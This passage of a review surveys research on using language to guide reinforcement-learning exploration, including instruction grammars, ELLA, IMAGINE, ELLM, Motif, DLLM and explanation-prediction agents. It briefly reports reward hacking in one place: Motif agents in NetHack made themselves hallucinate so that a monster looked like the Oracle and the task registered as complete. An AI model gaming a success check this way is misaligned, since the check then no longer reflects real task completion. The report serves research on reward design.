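Instructions clearly don't give the high-level policy reusable skills. It picks each instruction as a separate item from a list and never uses the words, so numbering the instructions from 1 to 80 would change nothing. Any benefit from grammar must therefore come through the low-level policy. The same method also did well without sentences, in a crafting game with fewer than 20 skills, each with its own network. It learned faster there than an earlier method that received an outline of each task's steps, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the reuse of experience across skills.

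### The same instructions without the grammar

Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing the form in which the low-level policy received instructions. One version replaced each of 600 instructions with an arbitrary code. The policy performed at least as well with these codes as with sentences, which fits Mu and colleagues' later result for L-NovelD. An agent that practises a fixed, fairly short list of instructions can learn each one separately.

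The agent given codes fell behind the agent given sentences as the number of codes grew. The researchers gave each of the 600 instructions 4, 10 or 20 different codes and picked one at random each time, so the longest list had 12,000 codes. With 20 codes per instruction, an agent sees each code a twentieth as often and has no way to tell that two codes mean the same thing. Paraphrases and synonyms had similarly expanded the 600 instructions to more than 10,000 sentences, but paraphrases share words, and the agent with sentences learned faster with the longer list. Nobody would choose to use 20 codes per instruction, so this result shows how codes scale but is not a fair comparison with sentences.

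A more demanding comparison used a network that compressed each sentence into a list of numbers and could reconstruct the sentence from it without error, but the list didn't present the information as separate, recurring words. Jiang and colleagues divided the instructions into practised and new ones in two ways. One split was random. In the other, the agent practised only instructions that didn't have "red" in their first half and was tested only on instructions that did. The table gives the average number of instructions fulfilled per 100-step episode.

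| Form of the instruction | Random split, practised | Random split, new | "Red" split, practised | "Red" split, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Compressed code | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random actions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

When given instructions as sentences, the agent lost no performance on a random selection of new instructions and kept 40% of its performance when "red" appeared in an unfamiliar position. It did reuse its skills, though far from completely. When given compressed codes, it kept 10%. That 10% is hard to interpret because the agent had learned so little from the codes that its poor score may reflect weak training as much as an inability to recombine what it had learned.

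Word order mattered too. An agent that received only the count of each word learned faster at first but levelled off at about 8 instructions per episode. This makes sense, because word counts can't distinguish "the red ball left of the blue ball" from "the blue ball left of the red ball".

### ELLA: finding out which small instructions matter

A two-level agent can only do what a sequence of its instructions can express. If it knows how to go to objects but has no instruction for picking them up, it can't put the ball next to the key. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) avoids this limit by using a single policy that always chooses basic movements. It uses short instructions only to give the agent a bonus for completing them while it works on a longer one.

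The method uses two classifiers, which are networks that give yes-or-no answers. The termination classifier predicts whether the agent has just completed a short instruction such as "pick up the green key". Before the main training starts, it learns from 15,000 examples of completed instructions and 15,000 of uncompleted ones. The relevance classifier predicts whether the instruction relates to the task. It initially outputs yes for every instruction and learns from the agent's successes.

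Suppose the task is "open the green door". In its first success, the agent picks up a red ball, a green key and a grey box before it opens the door. In its second, it picks up the green key and a blue ball. The program keeps only the green key, which the two successes have in common, and trains the relevance classifier on this shorter list. Nobody told the agent that a green key opens a green door, although someone had to include "pick up the green key" among the 36 instructions to detect.

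Bonuses can distract an agent, as they did when the agents of Zhai and colleagues took a 24-step route to collect extra keys. ELLA pays for each short instruction at most once per episode. If the agent completes the whole task, ELLA also subtracts the bonuses from the final reward, adjusted for discounting. A bonus of 0.5 that the agent earned ten steps before the end costs it 0.5/0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.55 at the end, which cancels exactly in the discounted total. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so they must be small enough that failing with many bonuses is never better than succeeding. Mirchandani and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

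λ < γᴴ · r_H / |G_ℓ|

Here λ is the bonus, γ the discount factor, H the maximum number of steps, r_H the reward for succeeding on the last allowed step, and |G_ℓ| the number of short instructions. For a one-room task with 128 steps and 36 short instructions, this works out at about 0.015, compared with a reward of almost 20 for a quick success. A designer who knows that good solutions are much shorter than 128 steps can use a larger bonus, which can speed up learning.

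Mirchandani and colleagues tested ELLA in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without bonuses and with an earlier language-based bonus, using six tasks and three runs per method. They report learning curves but no overall speedup factor.

ELLA learned faster on four of the six tasks. When the agent had to put one object next to another, the gain was larger in two rooms than in one, because random exploration is less likely to reach the reward in a larger space. ELLA also helped on the locked-door task, where an agent without bonuses rarely picks up the right key by chance. It brought no gain on a mixed set of tasks, many of which needed little more than walking up to an object. In those tasks, a subgoal can be nearly the whole task, as when the agent is told to go to a door it has to open.

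The gain was marginal on the hardest task, which combined two orders in sequence. There are over 1.5 million such instructions, so the agent rarely meets one twice, and the program usually has no second success to compare with the first. The relevance classifier might still have generalised between instructions with similar words, but its accuracy stayed low on this task.

A bonus for actions that change the agent's surroundings, which uses no language, also sped up learning on this task, and combining it with ELLA helped further. On the locked-door task, the combination was not significantly better than either method alone. ELLA also needs enough labelled examples. On one task, it did as well with 2,000 as with 15,000, but worse with 500. With 100, its termination classifier was right only 66% of the time and the agent failed to learn properly.

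### IMAGINE: making new goals from old phrases

In the studies discussed so far, people wrote the list of instructions, but in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), the agent can extend the list. The agent, IMAGINE, moves around a flat world with three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses, lamps and water. It can grasp objects and make animals and plants grow by bringing them the right supplies. It receives no task reward. At the end of each episode, a simulated caregiver describes what the agent has achieved, and the agent adopts these descriptions as goals. It also uses them to learn a reward function that judges whether a scene matches a sentence.

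The agent makes new goals by swapping words. If its goals include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", which differ in one word, it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then form "grow green tree", which the caregiver has never mentioned. The rule doesn't account for what the objects are, so it also produces impossible goals such as "grow red lamp". Only about 45% of the goals it produced were achievable.

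Colas and colleagues tested agents on goals that the caregiver had never described. Agents that invented goals achieved 76% of the test goals, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. They also interacted more with the objects around them, including in ways that had no effect, such as bringing water to furniture.

Better exploration did not guarantee better skills. When the researchers changed the rule so that fewer of its goals were achievable, the agents still explored more than agents without invented goals, but their success on the test goals did not improve significantly. Goals made of random word sequences didn't significantly improve test success either. The benefit came from combinations that had a fair chance of describing something possible.

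Plants are the most informative case. Animals in this world grow with food or water, but plants grow only with water, and the caregiver never described a growing plant. Before the agents invented goals, they brought plants food and water equally often, as they would for animals. Once they started setting themselves goals such as "grow green tree", they shifted towards water. The reward function had learned from animals what growth looks like, and it rewarded the agents only when the plant grew. So language suggested something to try, and experience corrected the mistaken analogy with animals. The caregiver made this easier, though, by placing a suitable supply in the scene whenever a goal began with "grow".

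Agents could reuse skills only when they knew the words in the instruction. They handled new combinations such as "grasp red tree" well without further practice, as long as they had met "red" and "tree" in other sentences. They failed with "flower", which had never appeared in a description, and without the word they couldn't invent goals about flowers.

Agents that invented goals also needed fewer descriptions. With a caregiver present in only 10% of episodes, they did about as well on the test goals as other agents did with one present in every episode. The goal-inventing agents did better when the same number of descriptions came at the start of training.

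### What the environment contributes

Language may not account for all of this recombination. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) kept the instructions the same and changed the environment in which the agent learned them.

In the first experiment, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional room learned to find every object in a set and to lift some of them. When instructed to lift one of the others, it succeeded almost every time. It also placed objects on a bed or tray with over 90% accuracy when it had previously only lifted them. The simulated physics made this easier, since lifting a pencil takes much the same movements as lifting a helicopter.

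The researchers then built a grid-world version of the placing task and cut the set to ten objects in both the grid world and the three-dimensional room. The agent practised placing three of them on the bed and was tested on the other seven. Test accuracy was 63% in the room but only 40% in the grid world, although training performance was close to perfect in both. In a third version, the grid world scrolled so that the agent always stood at the centre of its view. Accuracy rose to 60% with the same instructions. Hill and colleagues suggest that an agent that always appears in the same place in its own view has less to work out and can more easily split its experience into reusable parts.

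Movement helped in a similar way. An agent that walked up to the object named in a phrase such as "red ball" got every new combination of colour and shape right. A classifier with nearly the same network, which picked the object from a single still image, got 80% right. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles, so it had far more visual examples for each instruction than the classifier did.

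The number of words used in training also mattered. Hill and colleagues taught an agent instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. After practising "not" with 6 words, the agent was right on new words only 40% of the time, so it usually went to the object it should have avoided. With 40 words it reached 60%, and with 100 words 78%. This may help explain why Jiang and colleagues' agent struggled with "red" in a new position. Its table had five colours, so it had only four others from which to learn that any colour can go in that position.

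Finally, Hill and colleagues compared an agent that received language with one that did not. Each agent acted in a grid world with four objects of one kind and four of another. Only one kind earned a reward, and picking up a wrong object ended the episode. The first agent received the name of the right kind. The second had to guess, and the researchers counted only the episodes in which its first guess was right. Both agents did well above chance with combinations of colour and shape that were new to them, and their performance dropped by similar amounts from training to test. Hill and colleagues conclude that language may not have played a significant role in their other results.

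The caution is right, because the task without language is easier in one respect. After collecting a red square, an agent can look for more objects that look the same. It doesn't need a separate idea of "red" that it could apply to a ball. The experiment shows that an agent can handle new combinations without hearing any words, but not that, without an instruction to connect the two skills, it can lift or place objects it has never lifted or placed before.

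### A grammar that fits the simulator

The agents in all four studies started out knowing none of the words, so their gains, like L-AMIGo's, can't come from knowing what people usually do with balls and keys.

The grammar of the instructions divides the world the same way the simulator does. In Jiang and colleagues' table world, the simulator keeps a list of which objects are to the left of, to the right of, in front of and behind which others. The instructions refer to these same relations between pairs of objects, and the low-level network that works from object positions also compares objects in pairs. The arrangement task is a list of ten such relations, but only six are distinct because several repeat others in different words. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction set gives the agent "a substantial amount of pre-defined structure".

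In IMAGINE, recombining words to invent new goals helped only when the network already divided the world into the objects that the words named. The standard policy applies the same small network to each object separately and then combines the results, so a skill learned with one object carries over easily to another. When Colas and colleagues used a policy that processed the whole scene at once, success on the test goals fell to 17% without invented goals and 15% with them. The agent still had to learn the categories "animal" and "plant" from the way people's words grouped the objects.

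A direct test, which none of the four studies ran, would keep the world and the network the same and change the grammar. For example, "dax" could mean either a red ball or a blue cube, and "blicket" a blue ball or a red cube. This language could describe the same scenes with words that recur just as regularly, but an agent that had learned to push daxes would have no single property to look for. If agents learned as quickly with this grammar, recurring words would be enough to explain the gain. If they learned more slowly, part of the gain would come from the way ordinary words divide up the world.

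A poor fit between grammar and world is only one obstacle to reuse. Shanahan and Mitchell argued in 2022 that the transfer reported for agents of this kind was severely limited, because a useful concept has to apply well beyond the situations in which the agent acquired it. They cite a comparison of children aged six to ten with programs from a 2019 competition. In one task, food was out of reach on top of a pillar, and the solution was to push a box into the pillar to knock the food off. Neither the introductory video nor the practice levels showed the children anything on a pillar, yet 42% of them solved the task, while none of the programs did. The comparison did not test language, and the children had years of experience with the real world. But the task required participants to recognise, without being told which skill to use, that they needed to push one object to move another, and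 the instruction studies did not measure this kind of reuse.

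## Do subgoals suggested by a language model speed up exploration?

The agents in the instruction studies learned every word from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned from other text such things as what people do with trees, axes and cows, so it can suggest subgoals that a designer would otherwise have to supply. That text also includes many descriptions of popular games, which makes any gain harder to interpret.

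### From caption to reward

In ELLM, short for Exploring with Large Language Models, a language model suggests goals and a reinforcement-learning agent finds out how to reach them. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* introduced the method in 2023. It repeats these steps:

1. A captioner describes the agent's situation in text. For example, the agent sees water, grass, a cow and a diamond, faces the grass, and carries a plant.
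2. A language model receives this caption and a list of verbs, and answers with goals such as "drink water", "chop grass", "attack cow" and "place plant".
3. The program drops any goal that the agent has already reached in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes what it did.
5. The program compares this description with each remaining goal and rewards the agent if the best match is close enough.

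For the comparison, a pretrained network called SentenceBERT turns each text into a list of numbers, E. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, which cosine similarity measures:

Δ(c, g) = E(c)·E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

Here c is the caption of what the agent did and g is a goal. The value is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. With k goals and a threshold T, the intrinsic reward is

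rⁱ = max over i = 1…k of Δ(c, gᵢ), if this exceeds T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent chops the grass. In the simplest version, the caption is the verb and noun of the action, "chop grass". This matches one of the goals exactly, so the similarity is 1. If the threshold is 0.9 and the other goals score at most 0.5 (invented numbers), the agent earns a reward of 1 and "chop grass" leaves the list. Chopping more grass then earns nothing, because the best remaining match is below the threshold. To earn more, the agent has to try the water, the cow or the plant. When the researchers left completed goals on the list, agents kept repeating a few easy ones, much as Mu and colleagues' agents did when every message earned a fixed reward.

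The agent can practise this way without any task reward. The language model never chooses an action, and the program stores its answers for reuse. Without stored answers, a run of five million steps would include 27 hours of waiting for the model.

### Sensible goals and merely new ones

The main test took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and survives attacks. Players progress by unlocking 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. The original game has 17 actions, including an all-purpose "do" that makes the player drink when facing water and attack when facing a zombie. The researchers replaced "do" with separate verb-noun combinations, which brought the total to 260 actions. Most of these, such as "drink furnace", are useless.

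This change removed some human knowledge from the controls, but it also added many nonsensical options for the language model to rule out. In the original game, common sense about verbs would have helped little, because "do" already picks the right one. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on this design choice.

Over five runs, ELLM agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, while agents that explored for novelty averaged fewer than 3. An oracle agent, which earned rewards for exactly the sensible goals available at each moment, unlocked about 9.

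The most useful baseline, Novelty, rewards the agent once per episode for each goal that can be formed from the list of verbs and nouns, provided the agent performs the action in front of the right object. In front of a tree, the agent can earn a reward for chopping the tree, and others for trying to drink it, eat it or mine it. The oracle also rewards each goal once per episode, but only for goals that make sense.

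Both ELLM and Novelty also received the text captions as input, which helped every method tested. Novelty had the advantage in detecting successes, because it used an exact hand-written program while ELLM relied on similarity between texts. ELLM's lead therefore comes from rewarding a better selection of goals, not from extra information about the situation or a better detector. This makes the comparison stronger than one with image-based novelty. But because Novelty lacks both general common sense and knowledge of Minecraft, the comparison doesn't show which of them the language model used to select goals.

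The researchers then tested whether the practice helped with seven specific tasks. Continuing to train the practised agent worked poorly for every method, perhaps because rewards suddenly became much rarer. They had more success when they trained a new agent and let the practised one choose half of its exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely between runs. The version that did best on average also received the sequence of subgoals for each task, so part of its lead may come from information that the baselines lacked. Mining stone was so hard that the researchers had to reward each step towards it for all methods.

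### A third of the rewarded goals made no sense

The researchers sorted the model's suggestions into four groups, and then did the same for the goals that earned the agent a reward.

| Type of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense, such as "mine grass" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as making a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
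| Impossible under the game's rules | 5.0% | 0% |

The share of nonsensical goals doubles because the agent can "reach" them. For example, it only has to stand in front of grass and try to mine it. The agent can't reach impossible goals because no action in the game matches them, and it can't reach most goals that are wrong for the situation because the necessary object is missing.

Missing suggestions did more lasting damage than useless ones, which an agent can recover from once their reward runs out or by learning to ignore them. The model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so the agent earned nothing for making one and had little reason to learn how. The Novelty baseline would have rewarded it.

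Some of the common sense came from the researchers' prompt, which contained two example scenes with seven suggested goals, including the four in the worked step above. Those seven were among the 15 different good goals the model suggested, and six of them were among the 10 good goals for which agents earned rewards.

The researchers also tried a prompt with only two example goals and longer instructions. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the rewarded goals made no sense, yet agents explored about as well as before. A plausible reason is that a useless goal does little harm when it is rewarded only once per episode, as long as the useful goals are also on the list. Too many useless goals must still do harm, because Novelty also rewards all the useful goals and it did badly.

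The second prompt gave away fewer of the answers, but it is still a poor test of unaided common sense. It told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft, a game that closely resembles the test environment.

### Gains that followed the model's accuracy

Housekeep is a simulated house in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people said they belong. The researchers used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The robot moves, turns, looks up and down, and picks up or places objects, so it has to learn many small movements before it can reach a goal such as putting a lamp on a table.

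Here the program queried a language model with a yes-or-no question about every object-place pair, and accepted the pair if "yes" was more probable than "no". The robot earned rewards for picking up an object that wasn't in an accepted place and for putting it in one. The Novelty baseline earned rewards for picking up or placing objects in any new way, so it also encouraged moving objects but didn't indicate where they belong.

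ELLM had higher success rates than the baselines during practice in three of the four rooms. It did much better in the first two rooms, where the language model accepted 85.7% and 87.5% of the correct places, than in the other two, where the model accepted 50% and 66.7%. The model rejected between 87.6% and 94.0% of the wrong places.

Even at those last accuracy rates, many rewarded placements can be wrong, because most places are wrong for any given object. Suppose a room has 50 possible object-place pairs and 7 are correct. At the first room's accuracy, the model would accept 6 correct pairs and about 3 wrong ones. At the fourth room's accuracy, it would accept about 5 of each, so about half of the rewarded placements would be wrong.

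Four rooms are too few to prove that accuracy caused the difference, since the rooms may also have differed in difficulty. But the pattern is what we would expect if the content of the advice helped the agent. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who supplied the answers, and the researchers found some of the answers counted as errors reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living room table.

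### Comparing events instead of naming goals

A model doesn't have to name goals in order to guide exploration. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model's judgements about events in NetHack, where writing out every useful goal would be difficult. They showed a Llama 2 model pairs of messages from recorded play and asked which message it preferred. They then trained a reward function r to predict its choices:

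P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If one message has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 0, the model should choose the first about 88% of the time. A separate agent then learned to play using r as its intrinsic reward, which shrank as a message recurred within an episode. The language model made all the comparisons before this agent began training, so the agent could train without querying it.

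Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score without the model's judgements. Agents trained on both rewards did better still. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) describes Motif's NetHack performance as state of the art.

Combining the two rewards also produced a failure that neither produced by itself. In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Some agents learned to make themselves hallucinate, so that another monster looked like the Oracle and the program counted the task as complete. Performance on the task also changed considerably when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

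The comparison with score-trained agents shows that the model's preferences contain useful information. It is weaker evidence about where those preferences came from, because the prompt named NetHack and instructed the model to use its knowledge of the game.

### Practising subgoals in imagination

ELLM rewards an agent only when it reaches a goal that the language model has suggested for its current situation. DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models) extends the suggestions over several steps. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2025) built DLLM on a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next, so the agent can practise in imagined sequences as well as in the game.

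In Crafter, the program asks a language model for five goals every ten steps. The agent later imagines sequences of 15 steps starting from moments in its past experience. The world model predicts a caption for each imagined step, and the agent earns an intrinsic reward the first time a predicted caption matches one of the goals for that starting moment:

rⁱ = α · Σₖ wₖ · iₖ

Here wₖ is the cosine similarity between caption and goal (which must exceed 0.5), iₖ is the novelty of the goal, and α is a weight. Novelty comes from random network distillation, as in L-NovelD, so it falls as the same goal recurs in training. With α = 1, a similarity of 0.9 to a goal with novelty 1 gives a reward of 0.9. Once novelty falls to 0.2, the same similarity gives a reward of 0.18.

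After a million steps in Crafter, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4. The best earlier reinforcement-learning method, Achievement Distillation, used no language and scored 21.8. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, and DLLM's advantage depends on that weighting. In plain reward, DLLM earned 12.4 and Achievement Distillation earned 12.6.

The more informative baseline is Dynalang, which also learns a world model from images and text. Liu and colleagues gave it all the language information that DLLM had, including the suggested goals, but no extra reward for reaching them. It scored 16.4, so receiving the goals as input was much less useful than being rewarded for reaching them.

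Liu and colleagues then changed one part of DLLM at a time.

| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DLLM with GPT-4 | 26.4 |
| DLLM with GPT-3.5 | 24.4 |
| DLLM with double the intrinsic reward | 20.3 |
| DLLM with goals suggested without seeing the situation | 19.2 |
| DLLM with repeated rewards in one imagined sequence | 17.1 |
| Dynalang | 16.4 |
| DreamerV3, a world-model agent without language | 14.5 |
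| DLLM with rewards that never decline | 14.3 |

The paper calls the goals in the fourth row random, but the model's prompt still described its task as advising a player in a game like Minecraft and included five example goals. Even so, the score fell by 7.2 points, which is most of DLLM's 10-point lead over Dynalang. Much of the gain therefore depended on suggestions that suited the situation, while the remaining 2.8 points may come from having a generic list of Minecraft-like goals.

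More surprisingly, the agent in the last row, which had well-chosen goals and constant rewards, did worse than one with generic goals and declining rewards, and no better than DreamerV3. Well-chosen goals helped little unless the agent had a reason to move on from the easy ones.

The agent learned more from GPT-4's suggestions than from GPT-3.5's, even though a larger share of them were impossible in the current situation (38.8% compared with 20.6%). GPT-4 also more often suggested things the agent could do and hadn't yet done in that episode (38.2% compared with 17.4%). Like the results with ELLM's second prompt, this suggests that covering the useful goals matters more than avoiding bad ones.

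DLLM also led in two other environments. In HomeGrid, a simulated household, it beat Dynalang by 41.8%, and it improved further when the prompt included the locations of objects. In Minecraft, it earned 10.0 of the 12 rewards on the way to a diamond, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3, which received no language. The gain was probably smaller because the Minecraft task already rewards intermediate steps such as making a pickaxe, which left less for the language model to add.

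### Subgoals for recorded attempts

An agent doesn't explore at all if it learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts, but it still has to work out which of the recorded actions led towards a distant reward. *STO-RL* (2026) uses a language model for this. The model divides a maze into numbered stages, and the program adds a shaping reward to each recorded step:

r′ = r + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), where Φ(s_t) = −(t/T)·(1/k_t)

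Here k_t is the stage at step t and T is the maximum number of steps. In a maze with T = 200 and γ = 0.996, an agent that moves from stage 1 to stage 2 between steps 99 and 100 gets an extra reward of −0.996 × 0.25 + 0.495 ≈ 0.25, while one that stays in stage 1 gets −0.996 × 0.5 + 0.495 ≈ −0.003.

These extra rewards largely cancel when summed over an attempt, because each Φ is added once and subtracted one step later. Two successful attempts of the same length therefore have the same total, whichever stages they passed through. This avoids the problem that Zhai and colleagues found, where agents took a longer route to collect extra rewards. It also helps explain why the method tolerated plans that led into a dead end. A wrong stage changes when the agent receives a reward, but the agent makes no lasting gain from the detour.

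In the smaller of two mazes with continuous movement, STO-RL succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 24% for the same learning algorithm without subgoals. In the larger maze, the figures were 55% and 17%. A third method imitated the recorded actions and received the same subgoals as STO-RL. It succeeded in only 21% of trials in the smaller maze but 58% in the larger one, slightly more than STO-RL, although its routes were about 26 steps longer on average. In two simple grid worlds, every method found the shortest path, but STO-RL needed fewer rounds of training.

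The plain algorithm was at a disadvantage because the language model received a complete map showing the walls, the start and the goal. A path-finding program could have used that map to produce correct subgoals without any language. The experiment shows that ordered subgoals help an agent learn from limited data, and that a language model can often derive them from a map. It didn't compare the language model with a path-finding program, so it can't show that the model's broader knowledge added anything.

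### Knowing the aim but failing at the controls

All these methods leave the movements to a separate agent. Sasso and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could play Atari games by choosing the actions itself. They gave it four recent frames of a game and a list of actions, and asked which action it would take to beat the game. The prompt didn't name the game or explain its rules. They tested it on seven games with rare rewards and compared its scores with those of Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent that learned each game from experience.

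| Game | GPT-4o, no training | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |

In Freeway, GPT-4o recognised that the character had to cross the road and kept moving up. In Gravitar, it identified its own ship and an enemy, and worked out that it should fire. In both games, it had a large head start over an agent that had to discover these aims by chance.

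The head start disappeared when success depended on precise timing. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified the key as something to fetch but couldn't perform the movements needed to reach it. In Pitfall, it identified the need to jump over the pit but repeatedly failed to do so. Sasso and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. In Venture, the model instead failed to recognise the small pink square it controlled.

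The gap is a good reason to divide the work as ELLM does. Sasso and colleagues also let a language model guide an ordinary learning agent during early training, and found a significant gain in sample efficiency. They chose nearly ideal conditions and present the result as an upper bound.

### Exploring strategies instead of actions

Reinforcement learning can also train the language model itself to act. The model can use its knowledge from the start, but it tends to keep trying the same few solutions. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the model vary its plans more than its actions.

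Before each action, the model writes a short strategy. The program samples the strategy at a high temperature, which makes less likely words more common, and the action at a lower one. In one example, an agent using a phone had to change a file's extension from .md to .txt. With ordinary sampling, it tapped slightly different spots on the file name. Sampling different strategies led it to try different parts of the dialogue box, including the menu that changes the extension.

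The method also uses earlier attempts. After a failure, the program sometimes prompts the model to criticise its old strategy and propose a different one. After a success, it sometimes prompts the model for a new strategy inspired by the one that worked. Both kinds of prompt helped, and those that followed failures helped more.

Szot and colleagues tested strategy-guided exploration on phone control, calls to software tools, household tasks and programming. On the programming problems used for training, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training, the success rate was 64% with the best baseline and 73% with strategy-guided exploration, so the model had learned to solve problems that the untrained model had almost no chance of solving by repeated sampling. Strategy-guided exploration also did better than standard training on new tasks in all four environments,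 including new household tasks, where it succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 46.0% for standard training.

The baselines used the same pretrained model and the same instruction to write a strategy first. This tests the exploration method fairly, but it can't measure the value of the model's prior knowledge, because every agent had it. But the method helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and barely helped one with 600 million, which suggests that varied strategies are useful only if the model can already produce sensible ones. The main experiments did not test whether the models benefited from familiarity with these kinds of apps, rooms and programming problems.

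### General knowledge or knowledge of the game?

The experiments with ELLM and DLLM kept the familiar names of objects and actions, so they can't separate general knowledge from knowledge of Minecraft. Liu and colleagues' records of the goals GPT-4 suggested provide a clue. In Crafter, 10.8% of the goals could never be achieved in the game and 38.8% didn't suit the current situation, compared with only 0.5% and 7.7% in Minecraft itself. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft to the abundance of text about the game.

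This fits the idea that familiarity improves the suggestions, but the two measurements aren't directly comparable. A program judged the goals in Crafter, while people judged those in Minecraft. Researchers also prompted for goals that would increase exploration in Crafter, but for progress towards a diamond in Minecraft.

The language model in ELLM didn't suggest making a wooden pickaxe, which is a standard early step in Minecraft. This is evidence that the model wasn't simply repeating advice about that game. The main ELLM prompt referred only to "a game", not to Minecraft, and many of the model's good suggestions, such as drinking water and chopping trees, require no knowledge of games. At least part of ELLM's gain in Crafter probably came from everyday knowledge of what people do with things.

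Sasso and colleagues also tested language models in settings with almost nothing familiar to recognise. In a grid of 25 squares, the models easily reached a visible goal, but their performance fell sharply when the goal was hidden. They kept returning to squares they had already visited, even when told to use their record of past positions, while a reinforcement-learning agent with memory eventually solved the task. In a game of choosing between levers with unknown chances of giving a reward, GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms when one lever was clearly better, but struggled when the difference was small. The models' ability to identify things worth trying did not come with an ability to search systematically. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, so the results may not hold for current models.

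## Can text teach an agent about relations and causes it could not guess?

A language model that suggests chopping down a tree in Minecraft may be using knowledge of trees, the game, or both. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by building a world whose rules the model could not have learned from earlier text, for example by choosing new rules at random for every game. They then describe those rules to the agent. If the agent does better with the description, the gain must come from what it learned from that text.

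Such an experiment tests whether text can transmit facts about relations and causes in the environment at hand, not whether pretrained language already contains information about relations and causes that would carry over to an unfamiliar world. The two claims are easy to confuse because both predict that agents learn faster with language, but an agent could read a manual perfectly without knowing anything in advance about the environment it describes.

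### Finding the odd one out

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, put an agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out. The objects vary in colour, texture, position and shape (or size, in a three-dimensional version). One object is unique in one of these respects, and in every other respect the objects form two pairs, as in this invented room:

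| Object | Colour | Texture | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | Striped | Triangle | Corner |
| B | Purple | Striped | Square | Centre |
| C | Purple | Checked | Triangle | Centre |
| D | Purple | Checked | Square | Corner |

The answer is A, the only green object. An agent that has looked at only A, B and C can't know this, because B is the only square among those three and C is the only checked object. The agent has to compare all four objects on every feature. General knowledge about green things or corners wouldn't help, since the feature that matters changes from one episode to the next.

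During training, a program gave the agent two kinds of explanation. When the agent came close to an object, a property explanation listed the object's features. After the agent chose an object, a reward explanation gave the reason for the result, for example that the object was the only green one or that other objects shared all its features.

The agent did not receive these sentences as input. Its network had to predict them, which added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

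L = L_RL + λ · Σᵢ −log p(wᵢ)

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, p(wᵢ) is the network's probability for the i-th word of the correct explanation, and λ is a weight, 0.033 in the main tasks. For a five-word explanation, the sum is about 0.5 if each correct word gets a probability of 0.9, and 11.5 if each gets 0.1. To predict "uniquely green", the network has to keep the other objects' colours in memory, and the policy uses the same memory to choose. The agent needs no explanations after training, and all the tests were run without them.

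In the two-dimensional version, agents trained to predict explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without explanations. In the three-dimensional version, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, and random choice would give 25%.

The agents without explanations reached 61.9% because they relied on the easiest features. They solved the task when position was the relevant feature and partly solved it when colour was, but made little or no progress with shape and texture. When the researchers used only rooms where position or colour mattered, explanations did not help. The text helped agents get past an easy partial solution, though Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that enough data might also get them past it in most of these tasks.

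### When the reward can't settle the question

In another experiment, an agent could not learn from reward which feature identified the target. During training, the target was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents that had learned to explain only colour chose by colour in 95.5% of tests, and those that had learned to explain only shape or only texture chose by that feature in 87.5% and 86.2% of tests, respectively. All the agents received the same rewards during training, so the difference must come from the text.

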